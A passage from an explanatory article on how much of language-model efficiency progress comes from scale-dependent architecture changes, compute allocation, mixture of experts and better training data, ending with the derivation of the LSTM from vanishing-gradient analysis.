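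Some combinations also give no usable result. ShuffleNet learned nothing without batch normalisation, so the measured gain is infinite and its logarithm can't go into an average. Other combinations can't be built, such as rotary encoding in a plain LSTM, which has no attention for it to modify. For a historical question, it may be more natural to credit each invention with what it added when it arrived. That takes only one run per invention, but it favours whichever of two overlapping ideas came first.

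### What small experiments can miss

These experiments use models far smaller than the ones whose progress they are meant to explain. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues put the compute budget of a leading model in 2023 at about 10²², ten million times as much. Ablations on such small models can't detect gains that appear only at much larger scale.

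The old methods may also have better settings that nobody has found. Gundlach and colleagues call these "golden" hyperparameters and say that finding them could shrink the gaps considerably, as happened with SGD. They found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs, while the field has spent years learning how to tune Transformers. Some of the Transformer's apparent advantage may therefore come from more practice at tuning it.

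Pretraining loss and FLOP also leave out much of what makes a method useful. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text.) Normalisation and learning-rate schedules make training more stable, which can determine whether a large run succeeds. FlashAttention cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger model from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing FLOP. After pretraining, training a model to follow instructions can make it far more useful without reducing the compute used in pretraining.

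Neither group ran its own ablations of *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. Gundlach and colleagues concluded from published work that the design gives at most about 2×. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 7–11×, partly by comparing whole models that differ in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues also used estimates of 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 2× for mixture of experts and their measured 7.9× gives about 76×. That is probably too high, because it multiplies separate estimates, but Ho and colleagues' figure for the same period is 22,000×, about 290 times as large.

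## Gains that grow with training compute

One explanation for the gap between 76× and 22,000× is that some inventions save far more compute in large models than in small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of many sizes and compared how quickly each design's loss fell as training compute rose.

### Three fitted curves

The experiments covered Transformers of 12 sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of 16 sizes, from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The Transformers were either modern or "Retro", the version with four older components. All the models were trained on the same collection of web text.

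The best learning rate changes with size, so the researchers first did short trial runs on 5% of the usual amount of text. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, estimated the best rate at each size, and fitted a line through those estimates to set the rate for the full runs.

In the full runs, every model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice as many as in the ablations. At any given budget, one size gives the lowest loss, because smaller models have nearly stopped improving and larger ones have barely started. The lowest losses at each budget form a curve, and the researchers fitted this formula to it:

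L − 1.9 = A·C^α

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve and α sets its steepness.

| Model | A | α | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | −0.067 | 0.980 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | −0.089 | 0.998 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | −0.093 | 0.999 |

The small difference between the exponents has large consequences. Ten times the compute cuts the LSTM's removable loss by 14% and the Retro Transformer's by about 19%. Halving the removable loss takes about 31,000 times the compute for the LSTM and about 2,400 times for the Retro Transformer.

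The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the four changes between them as scale-invariant. They also found little difference in steepness between Transformers trained with AdamW and with SGD. The difference between the two Transformers' exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, might still matter at large scale. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate was the largest budget in 2023, the fitted curves imply that the modern Transformer is about 2× as efficient as the Retro one, compared with 1.33× in the small experiments. But the exponents are rounded to three decimal places, and rounding alone means the 2× could be between about 1.1× and 3.6×.

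### Why the gain grows

Suppose a Retro Transformer trains with compute C, and an LSTM needs g times as much to reach the same loss. Setting the two formulas equal gives

39.7·(gC)^−0.067 = 74.9·C^−0.089

and solving for g gives

g = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) · C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077·C^0.328

The gain g roughly doubles with every tenfold rise in compute because the Transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's. If the two exponents were equal, g would be constant. The gain is about 30× at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 280× at 10²⁰ and 2,700× at 10²³. Below about 10¹³ FLOP, at the very bottom of the tested range, the LSTM is the better model by this formula.

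The Transformer's compute gain over the LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP depends on which model has that budget. If the Transformer has it, the LSTM needs about 1,400 times as much, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to reach the same loss. If the LSTM has it, a Transformer can match its loss with about 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a gain of only about 230×. The second gain is smaller because the models are compared at a higher loss, where the ratio between the compute they need is smaller.

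Gundlach and colleagues define the gain at the old method's budget, which would give 230×. But their published total matches the other convention, which gives 1,400× from the fitted curves. They attribute 352× to the move from the LSTM to an early Transformer and 3.7× to a later change in how laboratories divide compute between parameters and data, for a total of about 1,300×. Rounding can explain the remaining difference, since changing the LSTM's exponent by 0.0005 changes the 1,400× by a factor of about 1.5.

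Both numbers are valid. An LSTM would have needed 1,400× as much compute to match a 2023 Transformer, while a laboratory planning a 2023-sized LSTM could have matched its performance with a Transformer using 230× less compute. The first number is more relevant to how 2023's models compare with older methods, but it relies on extrapolating the LSTM's curve far beyond the largest LSTM trained in these experiments.

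### Dividing the budget between parameters and data

Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the amount of data should grow about as fast as the model. Their recommendation is usually called Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it.

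Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change instead of measuring it. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss:

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

As in Ho and colleagues' formula, the first term shrinks with model size and the second with data. Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation amounts to N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶·C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴·C^0.27. Substituting these into the formula gives the loss of a model that follows it:

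L − 1.69 = 28,738/C^0.248 + 20.3/C^0.076

With the best division, a model reaches loss L with 5.4 × 10¹⁹/(L − 1.69)^6.5 FLOP. Dividing C by this amount gives the gain:

M(C) = C·(28,738/C^0.248 + 20.3/C^0.076)^6.5 / (5.4 × 10¹⁹)

With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. Its limited size adds 0.093 to its removable loss and its limited data adds 0.433, more than 80% of the total. The same compute, divided in the best way, would train a model of about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens. The best division of only 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP would match the first model's loss, a gain of about 3.7×.

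The gain is about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7× at 10²³. Near 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules give almost the same loss, so a lab at that scale would have had little reason to prefer one to the other. As training compute grew, Kaplan and colleagues' rule left models increasingly short of data.

The 3.7× is uncertain because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the badly balanced model has the 2023 budget. If the well-balanced model has it instead, the other would need about 9 × 10²² FLOP to match, and the gain is 7×. The second is the steepness of the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies an exponent of about −0.154 for well-balanced models, while Gundlach and colleagues measured a flatter −0.089 for the Retro Transformer and note that the earlier study used different text and split it into tokens differently. On the flatter curve, the same relative difference in loss would correspond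 to a gain of about 9×.

Neither adjustment changes the combined gain of about 1,300×, because the fitted Transformer curve already assumes well-balanced models. The adjustments only change how that gain is split between the Transformer and the division of compute.

### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues multiply the 352× and the 3.7× by 2.6× for the scale-invariant changes. The 2.6× is roughly the product of the 1.33× from the Retro-to-modern changes and their 2× estimate for mixture of experts. The total is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000× is 6.5 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the difference could come from better data, better tokenisers, errors in the exponents or many small innovations that they didn't test.

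| Change | Gain by 2023 | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better division between parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6× | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total on a log scale. Using either of the other estimates for the division of compute (7× or 9×) would raise its share from 16% to about a quarter and lower the Transformer's to somewhat over 60%, but the combined share would still be 88%. If that figure is roughly right, the final tally depends far more on how people found those two changes than on how they found everything else.

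Much of the gain from these changes came long after people found them. If laboratories had kept training at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the current fits would give a total gain of about 160× instead of 3,360×. The remaining factor of about 20 comes from using the same inventions with more compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20× over the period, less than the 32× they attribute to ten years of Moore's law. A university group with little compute therefore gained much less from the same inventions than a large laboratory.

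*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same comparison for 2017 to 2025, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. It estimates that efficiency rose 21,400× with the actual growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months, and 155× with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. The 155× gain comes mostly from the switch to the Transformer.

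The fixed-budget figure barely changed between versions of the paper, but the extrapolated totals changed a lot. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference gives a total of 6,930× by 2023, about twice the current figure. Working from an early version, Epoch AI extrapolated the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM to more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP, while the current fits give about 7,900×.

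Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the LSTM's and Transformer's exponents. When they made the difference 25% larger or smaller but kept the predicted loss unchanged at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had measured the loss, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the exponent without keeping any measured loss fixed, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but this test is less reasonable because the changed curves no longer match the experiments. Varying the irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 had much less effect.

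The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the log gain in all of these tests, so the conclusion that a few changes dominate is considerably more reliable than the 3,360× total. The total is within a factor of about 6.5 of 22,000×, but this only weakly supports the explanation, because the 22,000× is an extrapolation and the range around the 3,360× is wide.

### Progress compared with what?

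When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the old model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with the same methods as the last but more compute. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary (*dense*) Transformers, which use all their weights for every token.

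By the same reasoning as before, the gain of the modern Transformer over the LSTM rises as C^0.388, where C is training compute. If a laboratory increases its training compute 3.5-fold each year, this gain rises by a factor of 3.5^0.388, or about 1.63, each year. But Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts gives a 2× gain over a dense Transformer at any model size, so the growth rate of that gain is zero.

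Nobody in this example invents anything after the first year. The laboratory keeps getting better models by spending more, and someone who compares them with LSTMs would measure steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a fast rate of progress measured against an old method does not guarantee any improvement over current models.

Estimates of yearly progress based on published models can easily include this effect. Laboratories kept increasing their compute throughout the period, so a formula in which progress depends only on the date, like Ho and colleagues', can count gains from scaling up an earlier invention as progress made in later years.

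### How far the curves can be trusted

Epoch AI's main objection is that the experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ FLOP for Transformers and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions concern models of up to 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the LSTM needs 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments.

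Power laws fit the trained models very well, with 95% intervals for the exponents at most ±0.001 wide, but this doesn't show whether the same laws hold for larger models. The Retro Transformer's fitted loss is still about 3.8 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and about 2.7 at the 2023 budget. A model with a loss of 2.7 has learned a good deal about text that none of the trained models had learned, and the LSTM might fall further behind in learning it or catch up somewhat.

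The LSTM's exponent is also uncertain because few people have tried to train large LSTMs well. A better recipe could make the LSTM's curve steeper, which would reduce the gain at every large budget. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of 128 tokens but sent the error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have limited what the LSTM learned from earlier words.

They did make some effort to give the LSTM a fair chance. They tuned its learning rate the same way as the Transformer's, and left out dropout after finding that it raised a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a flatter curve. The modern Transformer's exponent agrees with a 2024 study by Porian and colleagues, who found values from 0.092 to 0.106. There seems to be no similar check of the LSTM's exponent.

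The remaining doubt is frustrating because the experiments were cheap. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors, and Epoch AI's author, who talked to the lead researcher, got the impression that the models were small for lack of compute. A large laboratory could easily afford to train LSTMs at 10²⁰ FLOP, which would test the gap with a thousand times as much compute.

Another objection, from Epoch AI, is that AI models improved over the year before its post without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependence can't explain improvement at constant compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely cause. It also notes that the early version of the paper implies an annual gain of 2.23× at 10²³ FLOP, far below Epoch AI's guess of 10×, although the two figures measure somewhat different things.

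Nobody has measured how the gains from training after the main run change with scale. Forethought suspects that the gains from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the technique behind recent reasoning models, depend strongly on scale. A model has to solve some problems before the training can reward it, and small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. But Forethought acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence for this, and no formula like the ones for pretraining.

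### Mixture of experts may also depend on scale

Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues understate the gain from mixture of experts by treating it as a constant 2×, and cites two studies in which the gain grows with training compute.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. In one set of experiments they kept the arithmetic per token fixed and increased the number of available experts from 2 to 256, so the model used a smaller share of them for each token. At every training budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the loss was lowest when the model used the smallest share, 0.8%. When they kept the share fixed and increased the budget, the gain over a dense model rose.

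They fitted a formula to the results with gains below 6× and checked it against those with larger gains. The formula predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time. They then trained such a model, with 17.5 billion parameters but only 0.85 billion active for each token, and a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model finished with a slightly lower loss and used less than a seventh of the compute.

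That last experiment is strong evidence that the gain can be much larger than 2×, but weaker evidence that the gain grows with compute, because it covers only one pair of models. The evidence for growth comes from the smaller runs, which span about two orders of magnitude in compute.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) also found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones widens as model size and training budget grow. The usual practice of making each expert as large as the layer it replaces turned out to be wasteful at almost any budget, which may be why earlier comparisons found such small gains.

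Forethought reads the second study as implying a 20× gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. This is hard to reconcile with Tian and colleagues' 7× at a budget 100 times as large, so the size of the effect is still unclear. There is also some disagreement about its form. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents, which would make the gain the same at every scale. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes the effects of design choices such as the number of active experts as interdependent, and notes that increasing one of them can first help and then hurt. Whether the gain grows with compute may therefore depend on which designs researchers compare.

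Replacing the 2× with 7× would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360× to about 11,800×, about half of Ho and colleagues' figure. But Gundlach and colleagues count only innovations up to 2023, and they say that the better ways of scaling the number of experts came later, so the larger gain belongs mostly to the years after their estimate ends. In their example of a series of models with no new methods, the 7× gain would also produce some yearly progress even against dense Transformers, all of it from larger training budgets.

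## Gains from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their 3,360× figure includes no gain from better data. In August 2025 an AI researcher argued from experience in the field that data had supplied most of what people called algorithmic progress over the previous three years or so. His main example was Qwen3, a family of models that Alibaba released in 2025. It has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He credited the difference to a larger amount of training text that was much closer to what benchmarks measure, such as mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

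This comparison doesn't hold compute fixed, and he admitted that he had no detailed evidence. He proposed training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on a 2022 dataset and a 2025 dataset, always with the same compute, to see whether the change in recipe or the change in data mattered more. He expected it to be the data.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe and a public collection of text, or *corpus*. The recipes ranged from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which has about a trillion English tokens that a classifier selected from an earlier web corpus.

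They trained combinations of the two from scratch with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination and compute budget, they varied the model's size to find the best balance between parameters and data. They scored the models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one gave a 12.0× gain, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7×. On a log scale, data accounts for about 66% of the combined gain and recipes for about 34%.

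These shares assume that the two gains multiply, for a combined gain of about 44×. But the measured gain from the oldest recipe on the oldest corpus to the newest recipe on the newest corpus was 1.57× a year, which compounds to only about 15× over six years, with error bars from 11× to 20×.

Suppose the 12.0× gain from the better corpus and the 3.7× gain from the better recipe are both relative to the 2019 corpus and recipe. Adding the better recipe after the corpus then gives only another 1.25×, while adding the better corpus after the recipe gives about 4×. On a log scale, data therefore accounts for 92% of the total 15× gain if the corpus changes first and 52% if the recipe changes first. The average over the two orders, which is the Shapley value, is about 72%.

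### Why the scores add but the gains don't multiply

The researchers nonetheless concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. They had tested all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in the scores. (This 88% has nothing to do with the share that Gundlach and colleagues gave to scale-dependent changes.)

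The score gains from two improvements can add even when their compute-equivalent gains don't multiply. Suppose a better recipe always adds 4 points to a test score and a better corpus always adds 10, so together they add 14. The compute-equivalent gain is how far a laboratory can cut its compute before the score falls back to the old level. Suppose also that scores fall faster as compute shrinks, so that the first tenfold cut lowers the score by 10 points and the second lowers it by another 20.

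The recipe's 4 points then offset a 2.5-fold cut in compute, and the corpus's 10 points offset a tenfold cut. Their combined 14 points offset the first tenfold cut and, on a log scale, a fifth of the second. That is about 16× in total, while the separate gains multiply to 25×. If the curve bent the other way, the combined gain would be larger than the product. The two are equal only if every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points for every combination of recipe and corpus.

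The 88% is also a figure for the whole grid, while the joint gain depends on one corner of it. Each of the 49 scores came from a single training run, so the remaining 12% includes both noise and any real interaction between recipes and data.

Oddly, The Pile, which draws on 22 sources including patents, legal opinions and program code, did much worse in the grid than the older and smaller OpenWebText. The researchers suspect that much of this text does little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

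### What loss and benchmarks can measure

Researchers can compare architectures by pretraining loss, but not corpora, because some texts are easier to predict than others. A model trained and tested on weather reports that all follow one template would have a very low loss but learn almost nothing. Testing every model on the same text removes that problem but favours models whose training text resembled the test. Gundlach and colleagues call perplexity, which is calculated from loss, "a dataset-relative benchmark".

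Ho and colleagues' 22,000× figure is also based on loss on standard text datasets, so it may include little of the gain from better data. That gain could therefore be larger than the 6.5-fold gap between their figure and the 3,360×.

The grid experiment and the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues also cover different changes. The oldest recipe in the grid was already a Transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch from the LSTM. It also leaves out the gain from Chinchilla scaling, because every recipe got its best split between parameters and data. Those two changes account for all of the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent improvements. Where the two studies overlap, their results roughly agree, with both showing modest gains from later changes to the Transformer.

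The researchers who ran the grid think compute efficiency understates the value of work on models, because much of that work made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits. Their own runs, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, were probably too small for such problems to matter much.

Measured gains from better data also depend on the benchmark. *OLMES* (2024) covers only multiple-choice question answering and leaves other tasks to future work. Filtering a corpus towards text that resembles exam questions and answers may therefore improve a model's OLMES results more than its writing or programming.

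### Choosing a filter by experiment

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared datasets at larger scale. They released 240 trillion tokens of raw text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran 416 experiments, using one fixed training recipe at each of five scales so that only the data would differ.

DataComp-LM scored models mainly on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers. With 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, models trained on four existing web corpora scored between 34.2 and 36.9. A model trained on the tenth of a cleaned web corpus that a new filter rated highest scored 41.0.

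A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the finished corpus scored 5 points higher than Llama 2 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with a seventh of the training compute. The two models differed in recipe as well as data. Gundlach and colleagues note that Li and colleagues claim a 10× efficiency gain for their corpus, but that most older web corpora in the same study are within 3× of one another.

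The filter clearly came from search. Li and colleagues tried several ways of choosing pages, including by the importance of their incoming links, by a language model's ratings of their helpfulness, and by how easily a small model could predict their text. A simple classifier based on words and pairs of words worked better than all the others.

The classifier learns from examples of good text, and the choice of examples mattered a lot. The score was 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles, and 41.0 when they combined instructions and their answers with posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for choosing training data. Adding sources with a good reputation, such as Wikipedia and books, improved the weaker corpora but made their best one slightly worse.

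Small experiments were a good guide to larger ones. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing training data, the results for models with 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those for models with 6.9 billion. For models with 2.8 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.98. Researchers can therefore reject a bad filter with a run that uses less than a hundredth as much compute as the full-size one.

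### Filtering with much more compute

This stability may depend on having plenty of text. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the pool of raw text grew with the training budget. The largest single-budget run, of 138 billion tokens, drew on a pool of 7.85 trillion, so even a filter that kept 2% would have left enough text to train on without repetition.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filtering when training text is limited. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The loosest filter kept about half the text, and the strictest, from *DataComp-LM*, kept 2.1%. They trained models of increasing size on each version, repeating the text as often as needed to find the lowest loss that version could give.

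With a model of 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text did worse than most of the five filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. With 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five. The researchers measured loss on three other text collections, all filtered or synthetic, which should favour models trained on filtered text and so bias the test against their conclusion. Scores on three benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

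Large models even benefited from web documents with their words in random order. When Mohri and colleagues added such documents to the training data, a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better than without them, except when there was eight times as much scrambled text as original text. They suggest that the model can still learn from a scrambled sentence about Paris and France that the two words are related.

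The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text rose quickly with the size of the sample. With a model of 1 billion parameters and a filter that keeps 13% of the text, it took about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens would beat that filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs today. The projection extrapolates from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full pool. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the limit.

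If the projection is roughly right, the gain from strict filtering shrinks as training compute grows, whereas the Transformer's gain over the LSTM increases. Forethought cites the paper as evidence that some improvements measured in small models may do little for the largest ones.

The 12.0× gain over OpenWebText could still grow with scale, because OpenWebText is small. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model on about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can just supply. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the best model needs about 370 billion tokens, or about 40 passes through OpenWebText. Mohri and colleagues cite a study by Muennighoff and colleagues that found diminishing returns after about four passes. The measured gain from data at large scale therefore depends on whether the comparison is with a small old corpus or with the raw web.

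### How people find better data

Most of the work on filters counts as trial and error. Li and colleagues tried candidate filters and kept the one that produced the best-scoring models. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) describes checking filters by training small models from scratch on the text each filter selects. *TBDFiltering* (2026) judged a newer filter by training versions of Google's Gemma 3 on 172 billion tokens and testing them on eight tasks. Models trained on the filtered text did significantly better than models trained on randomly chosen text. The comparison with an earlier filter was inconclusive because the two filters used different language models to grade the documents.

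People start with ideas about what makes text good, such as that heavy repetition signals an uninformative page. But these ideas are about text rather than how networks learn, and they can be unreliable, as the failure of Wikipedia as a model of good text shows. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented to the researchers behind the grid that many past improvements in pretraining data look like something automated researchers could find by testing candidates. The small test runs and clear scores in *DataComp-LM* are well suited to that kind of search.

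How often to repeat a corpus is closer to a fitted decision, since it rests on regularities across many training runs. The case against filtering is harder to classify. Mohri and colleagues offer a theory, which they describe as post-hoc, that a large enough model can handle good and bad text in separate components, so the bad text does no harm. However, Duchi, one of those colleagues, had already concluded in theoretical work with Cheng and Asi that cleaning data is worse than leaving it alone when a model can represent the noise. The result may therefore owe something to theory, although nearly all the evidence for it is experimental.

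Some gains in data don't fit any of the labels. The August 2025 argument cited Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written and human-labelled examples, and put each company's revenue at around a billion dollars, mostly from AI laboratories. Paying experts to write thousands of worked answers can improve a model without anyone discovering a new method. The grid experiment left out such purchases and synthetic text.

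A few of these improvements could be labelled diagnosed, most clearly the removal of duplicate documents. Earlier researchers had found that networks memorise text they see repeatedly, and Li and colleagues give less memorisation and more varied text as their two reasons for removing duplicates. Mohri and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that argues that pretraining on toxic text gives a model better internal representations, so that later training can remove toxic behaviour more easily. In that case, a claim about what the network had learned led to an unusual choice of data.

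Other cases may exist inside companies, which rarely publish how they choose their training text. The size of the gain is unclear even in the public cases. Li and colleagues compared two methods of removing duplicates and found scores within 0.2 points of each other, but that doesn't show how much compute either method saves. The toxic-text study concerns how easily developers can correct a model's behaviour, which a compute-equivalent gain in pretraining doesn't measure.

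## Gradient analysis, the LSTM and residual networks

Researchers found most of the better training data by trying filters and keeping the best. The LSTM, the recurrent network that the Transformer later replaced, instead began with a mathematical analysis. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, calculated why recurrent networks couldn't learn to use information from many steps back. He and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, then worked out what a network would need to avoid the problem.

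### Why the error signal fades

To adjust a recurrent network's weights, the computer works out how much each step contributed to the final error by passing an error signal backwards from the last step, one step at a time. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) outlines Hochreiter's calculation of how this signal changes along the way.

The simplest case is a single unit connected to itself. At each step it multiplies its last output by a weight w, adds any new input to get a number called *net*, and outputs f(net), where f is the activation function. By the chain rule of calculus, the error signal δ at step t is

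δ(t) = f′(net)·w·δ(t + 1)

where f′ is the slope of f. Going back ten steps therefore multiplies the signal by ten such factors.

Recurrent networks of the time usually used the sigmoid, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope, f·(1 − f), is never more than 0.25. With w = 1, each step back leaves at most a quarter of the signal, and ten steps leave at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about one millionth, an effect called the *vanishing gradient*.

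A larger weight doesn't solve the problem, because it also increases the unit's net input. This pushes the sigmoid towards the flat ends of its curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it strengthens the signals from recent and distant steps by the same factor, so the network still learns almost entirely from the last few steps.

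If the factor is greater than 1, the signal explodes instead. A unit with f(x) = x and w = 1.1 multiplies the signal by about 14,000 over 100 steps. Explosion was much easier to fix, because the computer can shrink any gradient that exceeds a set size.

In a network of n units, the signal can travel back along many paths, and the calculation adds their contributions. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber show that the total still shrinks exponentially if every weight is smaller than 4/n in absolute value, which is 0.04 for 100 units. Gradients can also vanish when the weights are larger.

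In 1994 Bengio, Simard and Frasconi published a similar analysis, along with a result about memory. According to the summary in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015), any recurrent network that stores one bit in a *stable attractor* must have a vanishing gradient. A stable attractor is a state that the network returns to after a small disturbance. This makes the memory robust, but it also means that a small change to an early state has no lasting effect. The gradient measures the effect of such changes, so it vanishes.

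### From the cure to the LSTM

The signal neither shrinks nor grows if the factor is always 1, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber required that

f′(net)·w = 1

for every value of net. The slope of f must then be the same everywhere, so f is a straight line, f(net) = net/w. At the next step the unit receives w times its old output and divides it by w, which gives back the old output. A unit that preserves the error signal therefore also has to preserve its own value. They chose f(x) = x and w = 1 and called the result the *constant error carrousel*.

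A unit that holds its value forever needs a way to take in and give out information. Suppose a network has to report at the end of a long sequence whether the first symbol was A or B. The weight from the input to the unit has to be large to store the first symbol, but small to keep later symbols from overwriting it. Training therefore pushes the same weight in opposite directions. The outgoing weight has the same problem, because it has to deliver the stored value at the end without disturbing the rest of the network before then.

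Hochreiter and Schmidhuber report that a unit without protection from these conflicts worked only on certain simple problems. They added two *gates*, small units that output a number between 0 and 1 and learn when to open. The cell's state s and output y are

s(t) = s(t − 1) + i(t)·g(t)

y(t) = o(t)·h(s(t))

where i is the input gate, o is the output gate, g(t) is the squashed new input and h is another squashing function. The state at one step contains the previous state multiplied by exactly 1, so the error signal can pass back through the cell over any number of steps without shrinking.

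They also anticipated or found smaller faults. Early in training, a network could reduce its error without remembering anything, so it tended to use the cells as constants. They prevented this by starting the output gates nearly closed. If the inputs were mostly positive, a cell's state drifted to large values at which h was almost flat, so they started the input gates nearly closed too.

The finished network learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. According to the 1997 version of *Long Short-Term Memory*, it also solved artificial problems that no earlier recurrent network algorithm had solved. The choice of problems mattered because many older tests were too easy. In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that guessing weights at random solved several of these tests faster than the algorithms researchers had used them to promote.

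The LSTM's central unit is the clearest case of a derived innovation among the major architectures. Its activation function and weight both follow from a calculation, and the analysis of the fault it corrects predates the LSTM by several years, so its inventors can't have added that analysis afterwards as a justification. The gates are closer to a diagnosed innovation. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber identified two conflicts and built a gate for each, but their argument doesn't determine the gates' exact form.

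### Learning to forget

The first LSTM could add to its memory but had no way to clear it. This was fine for short sequences, because the experimenter could reset the network between them. In 2000 Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins showed that on a continuous stream with no marked ends, the state could grow without limit until the network broke down. They added a *forget gate*, a number f between 0 and 1 that multiplies the old state:

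s(t) = f(t)·s(t − 1) + i(t)·g(t)

The forget gate was designed to fix a diagnosed problem, but it brings back a mild form of the vanishing gradient problem. The error signal now shrinks at each step by a factor of f, the gate's value. With the usual small random starting weights, f is about 0.5, so only about a thousandth of the signal is left after ten steps.

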